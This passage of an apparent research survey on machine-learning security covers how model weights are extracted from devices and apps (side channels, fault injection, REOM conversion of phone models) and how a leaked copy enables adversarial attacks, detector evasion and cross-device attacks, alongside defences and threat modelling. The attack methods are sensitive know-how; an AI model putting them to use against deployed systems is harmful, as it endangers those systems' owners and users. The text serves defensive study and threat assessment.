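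In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this method on two of Nvidia's Jetsons, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. They recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of a network on the Jetson Nano, using up to 20 million recorded runs. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters from one layer, using up to three million runs.

Both results gave only grey-box access because most of the network remained unknown. The attacker must also know the architecture beforehand. At about six minutes per weight, one computer would need about 57 years to extract a network with five million weights, although many computers could share the work. The team considered full extraction beyond its own resources but within those of a well-funded company or a state.

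Deeper layers were harder to recover on the Orin Nano because it adds four products at once. An attacker has to guess four 8-bit weights together, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Choosing inputs that make three of the products zero avoids this, but the team had not shown that it worked in deeper layers.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extended the method to Tensor Cores, the specialized circuits that now do most of the calculations when Nvidia chips run large models. They needed fewer measurements because they modelled many parallel calculations together and used the fact that one weight affects several results. For measurements taken close to the chip, their target was a small two-layer network. They also detected signals through glass, 100 centimetres from a desktop graphics card running a language model. That experiment was exploratory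 and does not show that anyone can steal a whole language model from that distance.

*Kraken* also points out that if a developer adapted a public model by changing only a small set of weights, an attacker needs to recover only those.

### Why nobody has recovered a full model this way

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no attack on a small device that had recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic size. Mohammadi and colleagues, however, credit one earlier attack, NNLeak, with extracting full models from an AI chip. The disagreement may depend on which models count as realistic.

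Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. Even 150,000 recorded runs were not enough to recover the exact value of every weight in a trained eight-layer image classifier. By comparison, such an attacker can recover the key of AES, a standard cipher, from fewer than ten runs.

Rounding is one reason the attacker can't always identify a weight. The simulated models used 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. If the running total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.002 gives the same stored result, so the attacker can't tell which weight produced it. The other reason is that a classifier discards information as it works, so deeper layers receive less varied inputs. The attacker needs varied inputs to tell possible weights apart.

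An attacker who accepts small errors needs far fewer runs. In the noise-free simulation, 5,000 runs gave a copy of the eight-layer classifier that was as accurate as the original. An 11-layer network took 20,000 runs. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 runs were not enough, and the computing already cost more than $5,000. With a realistic amount of noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million runs.

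These results also cast doubt on the expectation in *BarraCUDA* that deeper layers would not require more measurements. The *BarraCUDA* experiment used random weights. Qaiss and colleagues found that randomly weighted networks behave differently from trained ones, and that the number of runs needed grows exponentially with depth. Some researchers worked on both studies.

Recovering even a single weight at full precision is still difficult. *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents an attack for recovering one 32-bit weight exactly, using measurements made in advance to learn how the chip leaks information.

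### Whether an imperfect copy is good enough

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much errors in recovered weights matter. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues simulated such errors by adding random noise to trained weights. MobileNet, a compact image classifier, stayed above 77.8% accuracy only if the altered weights had a correlation of more than 99.94% with the originals. The best attacks they knew of reached 99.75%. DenseNet-121, which has more layers, needed about 99.7% to stay above 80% accuracy, so depth alone does not determine how sensitive a network is to these errors.

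Qaiss and colleagues instead studied the errors their simulated attack made, many of which soon disappeared. When they changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, rounding usually removed the difference from the running total within a few additions. This is better evidence about small errors, but a noisy attack on a real device could make larger ones.

Qaiss and colleagues confirmed that their approximate copies were good enough to produce adversarial examples. They also tested copies for which they had recovered only the early layers, training the remaining layers on labelled images. They then attacked the original with PGD, allowing changes of up to 5 brightness levels. Recovering more layers made the examples fool the original more often and reduced the amount of training data needed.

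### Skill, time and equipment

The four best-documented attacks all required specialists, but their equipment ranged from hobbyist electronics to a professional laboratory.

| Attack | Access gained | Time reported | Equipment and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühnapfel and colleagues, Hardware 4 | Control of the computer; possible white-box access | About six seconds per success, after preparation | Hobbyist controller board, soldering, knowledge of how the computer starts |
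| Tencent Keen Security Lab, Autopilot | Grey-box, with private queries | At least one second per query | A car, software exploitation and reverse engineering |
| Kurian and colleagues, Edge TPU | Grey-box: architecture | About three hours per layer | Motorized probe station, fast oscilloscope, ability to run other models on the same type of chip |
| *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Nano | Grey-box: some weights | 11 to 12 days to record and align the runs, then six minutes per weight | Electromagnetic probe, fast oscilloscope, identical device, signal analysis |

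These times exclude the months of research that may have come first. A later attacker can reuse much of that work, especially if the manufacturer keeps the same design. If an attacker can buy the device, fault injection is currently a more plausible way to get all of the model's weights than measuring them one by one. Side channels are more likely to reveal the architecture or a few early layers, which can still improve a surrogate model.

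## What changes once the attacker has a copy

An attacker with a working copy of a model no longer needs a surrogate or the target's answers. They can compute gradients directly, try as many altered inputs as they like in private, and submit one only once it works on the copy. If they also have the surrounding software, they can see how it prepares inputs, where it sets its threshold and which defences it uses.

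| | Without a copy | With a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the change | Guess it from a surrogate or estimate it from queries | Compute it exactly |
| Number of trials | The owner can limit them | Only the attacker's computer limits them |
| Failed attempts | The owner can see them | The owner cannot see them |
| Preprocessing and threshold | Infer them from outputs | Read them in the software, if available |
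| Defences | Guess how they work | Build the attack around them |

### What each gain is worth

An attacker who has the weights can compute exact gradients, so a ten-step attack on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes ten backward passes through the network. An attacker who has to estimate the full gradient at every step needs about three million queries for the same attack.

A copy is useful even if the attacker cannot get gradients from it. A computer that runs the copy 1,000 times a second completes three million queries in 50 minutes. The owner cannot log these queries because they never reach the owner's servers.

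The attacker can also discard failed examples before anyone sees them. Suppose each adversarial example made on a surrogate has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, and the service closes an account after three failures. The attacker then has a 51% chance (0.8³) of losing the account before any example works. With an exact copy, they could test the examples privately and submit one that works. These tests are less reliable if the live system runs a newer version of the model or prepares its inputs differently.

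Preprocessing can decide whether an attack works on the real system. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models*, describe an object-detection app that resizes each picture to 300 by 300 pixels. When they resized a picture to 256 by 256 instead, the same model gave wrong results. An attacker who guesses the wrong size may therefore work on an input that the model never receives.

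Their tool, built so that app stores could test apps, recovers this code automatically. It starts where the app calls the model, traces the code back to the user's picture and forward to the final label, and rebuilds those parts to run on an ordinary computer. Wu and colleagues then attacked 100 commercial models with full access and found 56% of them vulnerable. *TIM* (2024), a later version of the work, also converted 100 commercial models. Its figure for potentially vulnerable apps is 47%, according to Tsiatsikas and colleagues.

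An attacker who knows the threshold can work out how large a change they need. The 1,000-input filter described earlier gave a message a score of 2.5 and blocked anything above zero. An attacker with the weights can lower the score by 500 × ε, so ε = 0.005 just reaches the threshold, and ε = 0.006 leaves a margin of 0.5. Without the threshold, they might stop too soon or make an unnecessarily large change, which a person is more likely to notice.

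Finally, the attacker can design the attack around the defence. If a separate detector rejects suspicious inputs, an attacker with copies of both can look for an input that raises

L(θ, x′, y) − λ · D(x′)

where D(x′) is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much importance the attacker gives to avoiding it. Some defences instead add random noise, so the gradient points in a slightly different direction each time. The attacker can average many gradients to remove most of the noise. If the noise in one component is five times as large as the component itself, averaging 100 gradients cuts it to half the component's size.

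### Getting gradients from a phone model

An attacker who extracts a model file from an app may not be able to compute gradients right away, because the software for phone formats such as TensorFlow Lite has no function for it. Developers also often convert a model's decimal weights to whole numbers from 0 to 255 to save space and make the model run faster. The converted model rounds numbers between layers. A small change in the input usually leaves a rounded number unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to tell how to change the input.

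*Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) classed these models as grey boxes because an attacker could read their structure and weights, but TensorFlow no longer had an official tool for turning the file back into a trainable model.

Two years later, *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, by Zhou, Gao and colleagues, showed that the obstacle was mostly file conversion. The team searched 173,905 Google Play apps from 2021 and 2022, found TensorFlow software in 674 of them, and extracted 244 models. They first tried existing tools, which convert a model to a common exchange format called ONNX and then to PyTorch, a library that can compute gradients. This worked for only 16 of the 244 models (6.6%).

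The team then wrote REOM (Reverse Engineering framework for On-device Models), which makes three main repairs to the ONNX file before the last conversion.

1. **Whole-number weights.** REOM turns each stored number q back into a decimal weight, (q − z) × s, using two constants from the model file. With z = 128 and s = 0.02, a stored 140 becomes 0.24. The existing tools left this calculation inside the network, where PyTorch could not handle it.
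2. **Operations made for phones.** REOM replaces these with combinations of basic operations. For example, one operation divides a number, adds a constant, limits the result to between 0 and 255 and stores it as a whole number. The replacement does the same arithmetic but keeps the decimals, so the slope is no longer zero within those limits.
3. **Custom or outdated operations.** REOM looks for standard operations with similar names and runs each candidate and the original on 100 random inputs. It accepts a candidate if their outputs differ by no more than 0.1.

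With these repairs, 226 of the 244 models (92.6%) converted. The first two repairs worked every time, but the third worked for only 6 of the 24 models that needed it, which accounts for all 18 failures. Developers can therefore block this automatic conversion by using custom operations, though this may not stop an attacker who studies the operations by hand.

The converted models were close to the originals. For most of them, the average difference in output was below 0.001 of the output range. On nine image classifiers, conversion changed accuracy by at most 1.36 percentage points. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) also describes rebuilding extracted phone models in trainable form.

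Zhou and colleagues warned that REOM might not work on models compiled into machine code, because such files no longer list the network's operations. Since then, *NeuroScope*, by Wu, Zou and colleagues, and *NeuroDeX* (2025) have both aimed to recover networks from compiled programs. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe another tool, REDLC, that rebuilds trainable models from them. Compiling a model makes extraction harder, but it may not hide the gradients permanently.

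### How much better the attacks became

Zhou and colleagues attacked the nine classifiers with two sets of adversarial examples. They made the first set on the model that REOM had converted. For the second, they found a similar public model, trained it further on suitable images and used it as a surrogate. They then tried both sets on the original phone model. The table gives the success rates for PGD with 400 steps, counting any wrong label as a success. The budget limits the distance between the original and altered images, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

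| Classifier | Surrogate, budget 1.0 | REOM, budget 1.0 | REOM, budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 4.02% | 99.55% | 2.90% |
| Skin cancer | 3.02% | 100.00% | 1.91% |
| ImageNet objects | 10.23% | 99.65% | 89.03% |
| Sign language | 12.42% | 100.00% | 0.60% |
| Plants | 41.40% | 99.92% | 72.31% |
| Cassava disease | 30.86% | 99.87% | 57.97% |
| Plant disease | 1.96% | 100.00% | 0.80% |
| Insects | 23.89% | 96.27% | 41.82% |
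| Birds | 27.72% | 99.49% | 56.00% |

The paper's best-known result is that REOM raised the success rate on the ImageNet classifier from the surrogate's 10.23% to 89.03%, with perturbations a hundred times smaller. REOM also beat the surrogate with the smaller budget on four other classifiers, but on the remaining four it did worse than the surrogate and succeeded less than 3% of the time.

The smallest budget may also have little practical meaning. If Zhou and colleagues measured brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.01 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by less than a hundredth of one brightness level. An ordinary image file stores only 256 whole levels, so it could not record such a change.

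With the same budget of 1.0, attacks using the converted model succeeded at least 96.27% of the time on all nine classifiers, while attacks using the surrogate never exceeded 41.40%. The gap was even wider when the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, with success rates of 71.89% to 99.88% for the converted model and 0.02% to 10.59% for the surrogate.

These comparisons measure what gradients add for an attacker who already has the model file, not the whole value of keeping the model secret. The surrogate attack also relied on that file, because the team found a similar public model by comparing the structure and weights of public models with those of the extracted one.

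The size of the gap also depends on the surrogate and the attack. Zhou and colleagues used basic iterative attacks, which often transfer poorly. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite another team that collected answers from ten real apps, trained surrogates on those answers and succeeded 66.60% of the time on average. The rates are not directly comparable because that team attacked different models, but surrogates can clearly succeed more than 10% of the time.

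Zhou and colleagues also did not compare REOM with the best query-based attack. They ran two query-based attacks, but only to check that the converted models reacted like the originals. On CIFAR-10, Bhagoji and colleagues' query-based attack did nearly as well as an attack that used the weights, and a phone's owner can send the model on it as many queries as such an attack needs. Hiding only the weights may therefore protect a phone model much less than the table suggests, though query-based attacks would take longer.

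### Attacks through public base models

An attacker may not need a model's own gradients if its developer started from a public model. Developers often fine-tune a public pretrained network, called the base model, by replacing its last layer and training it on their own pictures.

In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) looked for such base models in 62,822 Google Play apps. They extracted 267 models, and 182 of these were identical models from a Google software package. They identified 43 of the other 85 as fine-tuned versions of models in TensorFlow Hub, Google's public collection.

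To find the base, they compared the order and type of the layers using

similarity = 2 × L_match / L_total

where L_match is the length of the longest sequence of layers that the two models share, and L_total is the number of layers in both models combined. If a base has 66 layers and an app's model has 64 of them plus three new ones, the similarity is 128/133, or 96%. The team treated 80% as a sign of a shared origin and then checked how many of the weights were also the same.

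Researchers tested 11 kinds of attack on ten apps whose models came from MobileNet, a family of small image networks, using ten pictures per app. Adversarial examples made on a model's base, the public model it came from, succeeded 23% of the time on average, compared with 7% for those made on a randomly chosen public model. The more a model resembled its base, the more often the attacks worked. The average success rate was 57% for a skin-cancer classifier that was 98% similar to its base, and 4% for a fruit classifier that was 30% similar.

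The paper describes all ten apps as successfully attacked, but its standard for success is low, since some attacks fooled a model on only one picture in ten. Some models may also have misclassified the same two or three pictures every time, with or without an attack. On the skin-cancer classifier, ten of the 11 attacks from a random base had a success rate of exactly 30%, and on another model, all 11 had a rate of exactly 20%.

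### Why a public base already gives grey-box access

A fine-tuned classifier has two parts. The base turns the picture x into a list of numbers that describe it, called features and written h(x). The new last layer multiplies these by its own weights W to get a score for each label:

scores = W · h(x)

If the developer trained only the last layer, W, the attacker can download every weight in the base, h, and calculate exactly how each pixel affects each feature. Only W remains secret. If the base has two million weights and produces 1,000 features, a last layer for ten labels has about 10,000 weights, or 0.5% of the total.

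The attacker can do without W by changing the features as much as possible. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested an attack that uses PGD to increase

1 − cos( h(x′), h(x) )

where cos measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For example, changing the features from (3, 4) to (4, 3) gives 0.04, while changing them to (4, −3) gives 1. The attacker does not know which wrong label will result, but the last layer has learned to recognize the original features and is likely to make a mistake when they change a lot.

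Arakelyan and colleagues trained 352 classifiers from 21 public base models and made about 20,000 comparisons between attacks and targets. Attacks built on the base model alone worked nearly as well as white-box attacks and better than those built on almost all surrogates fine-tuned from the same base. In a test with one of the base models, an attacker with its weights did at least as well on average as one who lacked them but knew everything about how the developer had fine-tuned it.

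They also report that it beat a strong query-based attack, but they allowed that attack only ten queries per image, and they say such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. The result therefore doesn't show whether using a public base works better than a query-based attack with the usual number of queries.

For attacks made on fine-tuned surrogates, the most important detail was whether the developer had retrained the whole network or only the last layers. Retraining everything made these attacks much less effective. This agrees with Huang, Hu and Chen's findings, since retraining makes a model less like its base. A developer who uses a public base can therefore make some attacks harder by retraining more of it, but may need more data to do so.

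An attacker who has the app can often learn more than which base model it uses. Huang and Chen compared weights to see which layers the developer had retrained, and read the file listing the model's labels to learn what kind of pictures to collect. They then trained a small surrogate from the same base model to distinguish the class they wanted to attack from the class the app most often confused with it.

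In a test with traffic signs, adversarial examples made on the base alone succeeded 34% of the time, and those made on this surrogate succeeded 78%. For a flower classifier, the rates were 14% and 48%. The team also reported success against 38 of 53 real apps with fine-tuned models. An app's label file helped the attacker choose training data, but some of the other apps had no such file. For others, the team could not find enough pictures for an unusual task such as recognizing prostate cancer.

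Other researchers assume the attacker knows even less. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) makes adversarial examples on public vision transformers and uses them against models that developers have fine-tuned for different tasks. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) aims for a chosen wrong label, and its attacker has the public base model but no access to the task the developer trained it for.

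A leak changes less for a model that stays close to a public base than for one trained from scratch, because the attacker could already get most of the gradient from the base. The leak still gives them the last layer, the exact decision boundaries and a reliable way to test each example.

### One copy serves against many devices

A manufacturer usually installs the same model on every unit of a product. *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting threat a cross-node attack. The attacker extracts the model from one device and uses it to make adversarial examples for the others, without having to break into them.

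Unlike a transfer-based attack, which relies on a surrogate model, a cross-node attack uses the target's own weights. Two devices with the same weights and preprocessing give the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between chips. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, adversarial examples made on one device worked on the others 100% of the time when all the devices ran identical models.

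This makes an expensive extraction worthwhile. If it costs C to extract the model and c to attack each device afterwards, attacking n devices costs

C / n + c

per device. An extraction that costs $50,000 adds only 50 cents per device if there are 100,000 of them. A manufacturer that compares the cost of opening one device with the value of that device will therefore underestimate the risk.

Researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab used one Tesla to develop road stickers that could mislead others, though they treated its networks largely as black boxes. An attack developed on one device may also work on devices running different products, since different apps can share a model. Sun and colleagues, for example, found the same liveness detector in 81 apps.

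However, the attacker still has to get the altered input to the other device. Anyone can put a sticker on a road, but altering the photo that a stranger takes of a skin mark is much harder. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe one attack that avoids this problem by changing an app's preprocessing code instead of the picture, but the victim would have to install the modified app. Cross-node attacks are therefore most serious where attackers can choose the input themselves or place objects in front of the camera.

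### Why defences that depend on secrecy stop working

Many defences of a black-box model interfere with the attacker's search for adversarial examples. Query limits slow the search, hidden or rounded scores make each answer less informative, and checks for repeated inputs can reveal the search. After a leak, the attacker can search on their own computer, where none of these defences operate.

Without a copy, an attacker using RayS, an attack that relies only on the classifier's output labels, would need about 25 accounts to disguise one image if the service closed each account after ten flagged uploads. With an exact copy, they would need one account and one upload. The classifier would not flag that upload, and there would be nothing unusual for the service to detect even if all its defences were working.

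Encryption and obfuscation make it harder to get the first copy of a model, but they have no effect on someone who already has one. Fixing the leak protects the next model but not the one that was copied. A fixed secret inside the software, such as an unusual way of cropping images, doesn't help either, because the attacker can copy it along with the model.

Defences that change how the model itself responds can still work after a leak. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, and it classified half of the altered images correctly even when the attacker had its weights. It classified more of them correctly when the attacker had only a similar network.

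Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of training did much worse, stopping none of the attacks between devices. They allowed changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 levels, while Mądry and colleagues allowed 8, which may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues were also comparing the training with their own method, which gives each device a slightly different model.

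A separate check also keeps much of its value if the attacker has not copied it. If a second model on a server reviews the phone model's decisions, the leaked copy is only a surrogate for that second model, and the attacker must again guess whether an adversarial example will transfer.

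## Deciding how much access to assume when testing

A developer who tests a model against adversarial examples has to decide whether the simulated attacker gets a copy of the model. The decision affects which defences look worthwhile. Query limits help only while the model stays secret, and training a model to resist attackers who have its weights usually makes it less accurate for ordinary users. Some researchers would always give the attacker the model, some would give only the access an outsider can get, and others would base the decision on what real attackers do.

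### Assuming that the attacker has the model

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. After a leak, a key is easier to change than a design that many people and machines depend on.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to expect a defence's method to stay secret, even if the attacker has no access to the model. A developer may keep a small amount of information secret if the developer can replace it efficiently after a leak and someone who queries the system can't extract any of it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed set of random numbers added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover them by subtracting the expected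 output from the actual one.

A model's weights do badly on both tests. Replacing them means training another model, and adversarial examples made on the old model may still work on the new one. An attacker can also extract the weights by querying the model, at least if it is small.

Assuming white-box access also covers weaker attackers. Someone with the weights can do everything that someone without them can, so a model that withstands the first also withstands the second, though the reverse doesn't follow. The weights also help testers find rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a tester with the weights can search for one directly.

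### Assuming that the model stays secret

The main objection to defending against white-box attacks is the loss of accuracy. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) compared models with and without adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. The best ImageNet model trained to resist white-box attacks classified 63.0% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 80.4% for an undefended model. Few companies would accept a drop of 17 percentage points to stop an attack that may never happen.

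Sitawarin and colleagues propose using ordinary security measures to keep the weights secret, hide scores, and limit and monitor queries. The model then only has to resist the attacks those measures can't stop, mainly transfer-based attacks from public models. They assume an attacker who can use any public model built for the same task and submit finished adversarial examples, but cannot train a surrogate or run a query-based attack.

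Their method, PubDef, works as follows.

1. Sort the public models into three or four groups by how their developers trained them, for example on ordinary images, on adversarial examples or on corrupted images.
2. Choose one model from each group.
3. Make adversarial examples on the chosen models with PGD.
4. Train the new model on these examples and on ordinary images, using the correct labels for both.

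Standard adversarial training generates new adversarial examples against the model throughout training. PubDef generates its examples once, in advance, which cuts training time roughly in half.

The team tested PubDef against 264 attacks, pairing each of 11 attack methods with each of 24 public models. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images and under the most successful of these attacks.

| Test | Undefended | Best white-box adversarial training | PubDef |
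|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary images | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, under attack | 0.0% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, ordinary images | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, under attack | 0.0% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

PubDef was trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 70.6% against those and 63.0% against the strongest of the others, so most of the protection carried over to new attacks.

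PubDef offers no protection if its weights leak, since PGD using those weights reduced its accuracy to 0%. A query-based attack that used scores cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8% with 1,000 queries. Adding random noise as a further defence raised that to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 96.1% to 88.9%. An adversarially trained model with the same noise scored 78.9% under attack and 85.0% on ordinary images. Most of PubDef's advantage over adversarial training therefore disappears if attackers can send 1,000 queries. The noise may also be less effective than these figures suggest, because Carlini and colleagues warn that randomness often defeats query-based attacks not adapted to it.

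PubDef is fairly close to Kerckhoffs's principle, with the model's weights in effect serving as the key. Its attacker knows how the defence works and picks the best of the 264 attacks, so only the weights are secret. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend the method only where a developer can keep the weights secret, which excludes models installed on users' devices.

### Starting from what attackers do

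Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that research on defences had mostly studied small changes to an input without tying them to any specific security problem. Their example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognizes copyrighted video. The viewers don't mind if the picture has an odd border or comes from a camera pointed at a television, and pirates use such tricks in practice. A test that allows changes of 8 brightness levels is weak evidence of whether the software would catch them.

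Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples among phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, a security company's image-based detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. The team looked through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20), none of which requires gradients or any knowledge of the model.

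In a talk the following year, Apruzzese and colleagues conceded that they could not yet prove the claim in their title. Researchers cannot tell from an altered page how its maker chose the alteration. The sample also left out every page the detector had confidently classified as harmless, where the most successful adversarial examples would be.

Attackers may avoid gradients because other parts of the job take more resources. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common trace. They also studied a 2021 contest in which entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winning pair used 320 queries and finished on day 42, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did. Another entrant, working alone, needed 608 queries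 but finished on day 12. A test that counts only queries does not measure this difference in time and skill.

A copy of the model may remove only one of several obstacles. To post spam on Facebook, an attacker has to avoid checks for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts and unusual behaviour before a model examines the content. Attackers who are blocked usually can't tell which check they failed.

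Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could reach. Only 4.1% said that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires. The conditions for a black-box attack existed in 34.6% of cases. When outsiders could send queries, they usually had either a limit below 100 or no limit. The survey measured the access that companies allow and did not measure theft. Of the respondents, 48.1% said they fine-tuned other developers' models, which can give an attacker grey-box access if those models are public.

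*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't compute such a system's gradients and have no ready way to query it, so the paper describes simple, blind changes to network traffic as more practical.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that many companies can deal with the threat more cheaply outside the model. They compare an ordinary model with accuracy A with a robust one. If a share p of all inputs are adversarial and always fool the ordinary model but give the robust model no extra trouble, the robust model is worth using only if it loses less than

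A × p

in accuracy. With an accuracy of 95% and 1% of inputs adversarial, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

Real robust models do worse on adversarial inputs than on ordinary ones. In the ImageNet results above, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 17.4 points on ordinary images and raised it by 36.2 on adversarial ones, so it would reduce total errors only if more than about 32% of inputs were adversarial. PubDef lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on ordinary images and raised it by 63.0 on adversarial ones, so the threshold is only about 3%.

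These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the required shares fall to about 0.5% and 0.03%. Raff and colleagues accept that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts.

Their alternatives include requiring a credit card or security key to use the model, adding hand-written rules, and retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working. They also recommend having people check a random sample of the model's decisions so the company can estimate p.

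But Raff and colleagues do consider robust models necessary after a breach has exposed the model or its data, and when a company ships the model to users who can reverse-engineer it. One of their examples is Cylance's antivirus product. Sitawarin and colleagues also exclude models on users' devices from their defence. The disagreement over access is therefore mostly about models that stay on servers.

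A copy of the model could still be useful to attackers even if, as the evidence suggests, they avoid gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one. This attacker never computes a gradient, but would still benefit from a private copy to test the changes on.

### Defences that only hide gradients

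A defence can pass a white-box test and then fail against a black-box attack. The claim that a model which withstands attackers with the weights also withstands everyone else can still hold, because a test covers only the attacks that the tester runs. PGD, for example, can fail on a model whose gradients are obscured but which is still vulnerable to other attacks.

Suppose a model rounds each input value to the nearest 0.1. Its gradient is then zero, as in the phone models that round numbers between layers, so it appears to withstand PGD. An attacker allowed to change each value by 0.05 can still raise 0.52 to 0.57, which the model rounds to 0.6. A query-based attacker who tries changes of that size will see the score change. A surrogate without the rounding step has an ordinary gradient, which may also help the attacker find changes that work on the target.

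*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways in which defences hide gradients:

- A step such as rounding makes the gradient zero or wrong.
- Randomness makes the gradient different each time.
- A very long calculation makes the gradient vanishingly small or enormous.

The paper examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, and four of the seven models ended with an accuracy of 0%. To get past a step like rounding, the attack runs the model normally but calculates the gradient as if the step were not there. The resulting direction is slightly wrong, but good enough over many iterations. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not depend on hidden gradients, and their CIFAR-10 model kept 47% accuracy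 under attack.

Several results should make a tester suspect hidden gradients:

- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- One large step works better than many small ones.
- A larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited one does not bring it to 100%.
- Random changes find adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.

Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks input by input, because average success rates can hide misleading gradients. Suppose PGD fools a model on 40 of 100 images and a query-based attack fools it on 30. PGD looks stronger, as expected of an attack that uses the model's gradients. But if PGD failed on 20 of those 30 images, the gradients are probably misleading on those 20. An attacker with a copy of the model can run both attacks and will succeed on 60 images, so the tester should report 60%.

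### Estimating the effect of a leak

Suppose a company installs a model on a million devices, and each owner independently has a one-in-a-million chance of extracting and sharing it. The chance that at least one owner does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Suppose also that attacks succeed 89% of the time after a leak and 10% of the time before one, as they did against the ImageNet phone classifier in the previous section, though with different perturbation budgets. The overall success rate is then

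0.63 × 89% + 0.37 × 10% ≈ 60%

More generally, if P is the chance of a leak, W the attacker's success rate with the model and B the rate without it, the overall success rate is B + P(W − B). If every attacker had the model, the rate would be W. Secrecy therefore lowers the rate by (1 − P)(W − B), which is 29 percentage points in the example. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Case | Chance of a leak | Overall success rate | Reduction due to secrecy |
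|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 63% | 60% | 29 points |
| 100,000 devices | 10% | 18% | 71 points |
| 10 million devices | Over 99.9% | 89% | Almost none |
| Server only; 20 staff, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it | 2% | 12% | 77 points |
| Success after a leak falls to 50% | 63% | 35% | 15 points |
| Success before a leak rises to 67% | 63% | 81% | 8 points |

Keeping a model secret helps less when black-box attacks are stronger, even though the model is no more likely to leak. A success rate of 67% is plausible, since one team used surrogate models to attack ten real apps and succeeded about that often. A company that tests only a weak black-box attack will therefore overestimate how much secrecy helps.

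The least certain input is the chance per owner, which nobody has measured. If it is ten times lower than assumed, the chance of a leak falls from 63% to 10%. If it is ten times higher, a leak is almost certain.

Owners' chances of extracting the model are also not independent. Perhaps none of them can extract it while the device's protection holds, but thousands can if someone publishes a way around it. If there is a 10% chance that someone publishes such a method, the chance of a leak is about 10% whether there are one million devices or ten million. The calculation also needs a time period, because a yearly chance of 63% becomes more than 99% over five years.

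The same reasoning can help a developer choose a defence. On ImageNet, PubDef was 63.0% accurate under attack while its weights were secret, but white-box PGD would reduce that to zero. The adversarially trained model was 36.2% accurate against transfer-based attacks and can do no better against an attacker who has its weights. If P is the chance of a leak, PubDef's average accuracy under attack is 63.0% × (1 − P), which is above 36.2% as long as P is below about 43%. On CIFAR-10 the limit is about 22%. The true limits are somewhat higher, because adversarially trained models also lose accuracy after a leak. Average accuracy may still be the wrong guide for a bank or a carmaker, which might prefer a weaker defence to one that could fail completely after a leak.

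### Writing the threat model

A threat model should be specific enough for a test to prove it wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend describing what the attacker knows about every component of the system, not just the model. A developer can use the estimates above when writing this description.

1. Write down which wrong outputs would cause harm and what the attacker may change to get them. A phishing page, for example, only has to convince its victim.
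2. List everyone who holds a copy of the model or part of it, including staff, customers, suppliers and device owners. Include backups and any public model on which it is based.
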